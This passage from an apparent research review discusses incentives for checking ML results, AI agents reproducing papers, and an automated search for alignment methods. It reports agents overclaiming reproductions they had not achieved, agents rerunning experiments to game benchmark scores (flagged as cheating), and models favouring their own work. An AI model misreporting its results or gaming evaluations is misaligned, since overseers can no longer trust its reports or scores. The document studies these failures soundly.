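The last row of the table roughly describes an academic group whose largest experiment is the one in its paper. A check uses more compute than it can save such a group. But if one reader later spends 5,000 GPU-hours because of the paper, a check that catches 80% of failures would have saved that reader 1,200 GPU-hours on average, which is 24 times the compute the check used. That saving goes to the reader, while the group has to run the check and may lose a publishable result.

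The publication system does little to correct this. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites an argument by Varoquaux and Cheplygina that researchers optimize for publication as long as nothing rewards clarity. *Position* (2025) argues that accepting flawed papers encourages others to do less rigorous work and wastes the time of researchers who build on the flawed work. It calls for machine learning conferences to open a track for refutations and critiques. Such a track would at least give researchers a publication for finding that a lesson fails. AI companies have good reason to check a lesson before a large training run, but little reason to share the result with competitors.

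### Reproduction by AI agents

AI agents could make checking results cheap enough that incentives matter less. Salunkhe and colleagues asked four agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Each result came from the cheapest experiment that supported the paper's main claim. The best success rate was 41% for papers released with code, data and trained weights, 27% when there were no weights, and 15% when there was no code. The average run cost $12.21, which comes to $66 per confirmed reproduction.

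People have done better than the agents without the original code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers this way, though those papers were older. When the agents failed, they had often written their own version of a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Lack of computing power was not the main cause, since unsuccessful runs used only 29% of their allowance on average.

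The agents also judged their own success poorly. They claimed 128 reproductions, while a separate AI auditor confirmed 73. The auditor confirmed 10 runs for MiniMax-M2.7, which had claimed 43, and 27 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had claimed only 19. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the strongest agents would probably do better.

Wang and colleagues tested agents built on Claude and Gemini models on 36 papers from the 2026 ICML conference. The agents reproduced 76.4% of results with the original code. They reproduced 92.6% when another agent had repaired the code and packaged it with a working environment, scripts and a guide. These rates are higher partly because the test included only results that people had already reproduced. Of the 1,463 results that Wang and colleagues started with, 12.5% did not match the published score when people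 ran the experiments, and people could not run another 17% with the available code, files or computing power.

A failed reproduction can be the fault of the paper or of whoever tried to reproduce it. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and at least one was falsified or contested in 23%. But independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

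Even a successful reproduction may not confirm that one dataset beats another. *ReproBridge* tests only the scores of each paper's own method and leaves out the baselines. Its tolerance can also be wider than the difference in question. Wang and colleagues had five people run each experiment, and they accept an agent's score if it falls within

$$\bar{x} \pm 2.78\, s\,\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five scores. (The margin is never less than 1% of the mean.) If $s$ is 1 point, the margin is about 3 points. For two datasets that differ by 2 points, an agent could therefore reproduce both scores and still get the order wrong.

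Agents may be more useful for testing data lessons under changed conditions than for repeating experiments exactly. Once an agent has the original code working, it could train a different base model on both datasets. This would take more compute than a simple reproduction, but it would test whether the lesson holds for another model, which is what a developer needs to know.

### Automated search for safety methods

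Agents can also run many small experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). An agent proposed a training method and data, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the model's scores on several safety tests, and tried again. The agents produced 1,601 methods. They could not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

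For each failure, the method with the best score also improved the model on a test that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then tried one method per failure on a larger model, up to 4.7 times the size, and it improved too. This is good evidence that experiments on small models can find methods that also work on unseen tests and larger models. It doesn't show that the methods would rank in the same order on larger models, because Chen and colleagues trained those models only with the chosen methods. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the results did not generalize.

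Most of the 1,601 methods were similar. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. The agents had read the same literature and could see each other's results, so their agreement is weak evidence that these are the best approaches. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The agents did at least as well as before on the tests they were optimizing for. In separate behavioral audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

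Larger training sets did not improve the scores in 30 minutes of training. That is little time for a model to benefit from a large dataset, so the result resembles the lesson from LIMA but is weak evidence about longer runs.

The best scores also benefit from luck, because each is the highest of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it really was. Some agents tried to exploit this by rerunning the same thing in the hope of a better score, which was involved in 26 of the 39 methods flagged for cheating. The test that the agents never saw is a partial safeguard, since a lucky score on one test shouldn't carry over to another.

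Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, though the researchers had only one attempt at each idea. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results. But people chose the failures and the benchmarks, so the study shows that agents can find good methods for a well-defined problem. It didn't test whether they can choose the right problem.

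Models seem weaker at judging research than at running experiments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. An agent with these habits might leave a baseline untuned, or report an average gain without noticing that it all came from one benchmark.

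According to Salunkhe and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments but still decide which results to trust. Hong's findings support that division of work for now, but it may not last long. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in Hong's tests, while the leading models averaged 65% a month earlier in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).
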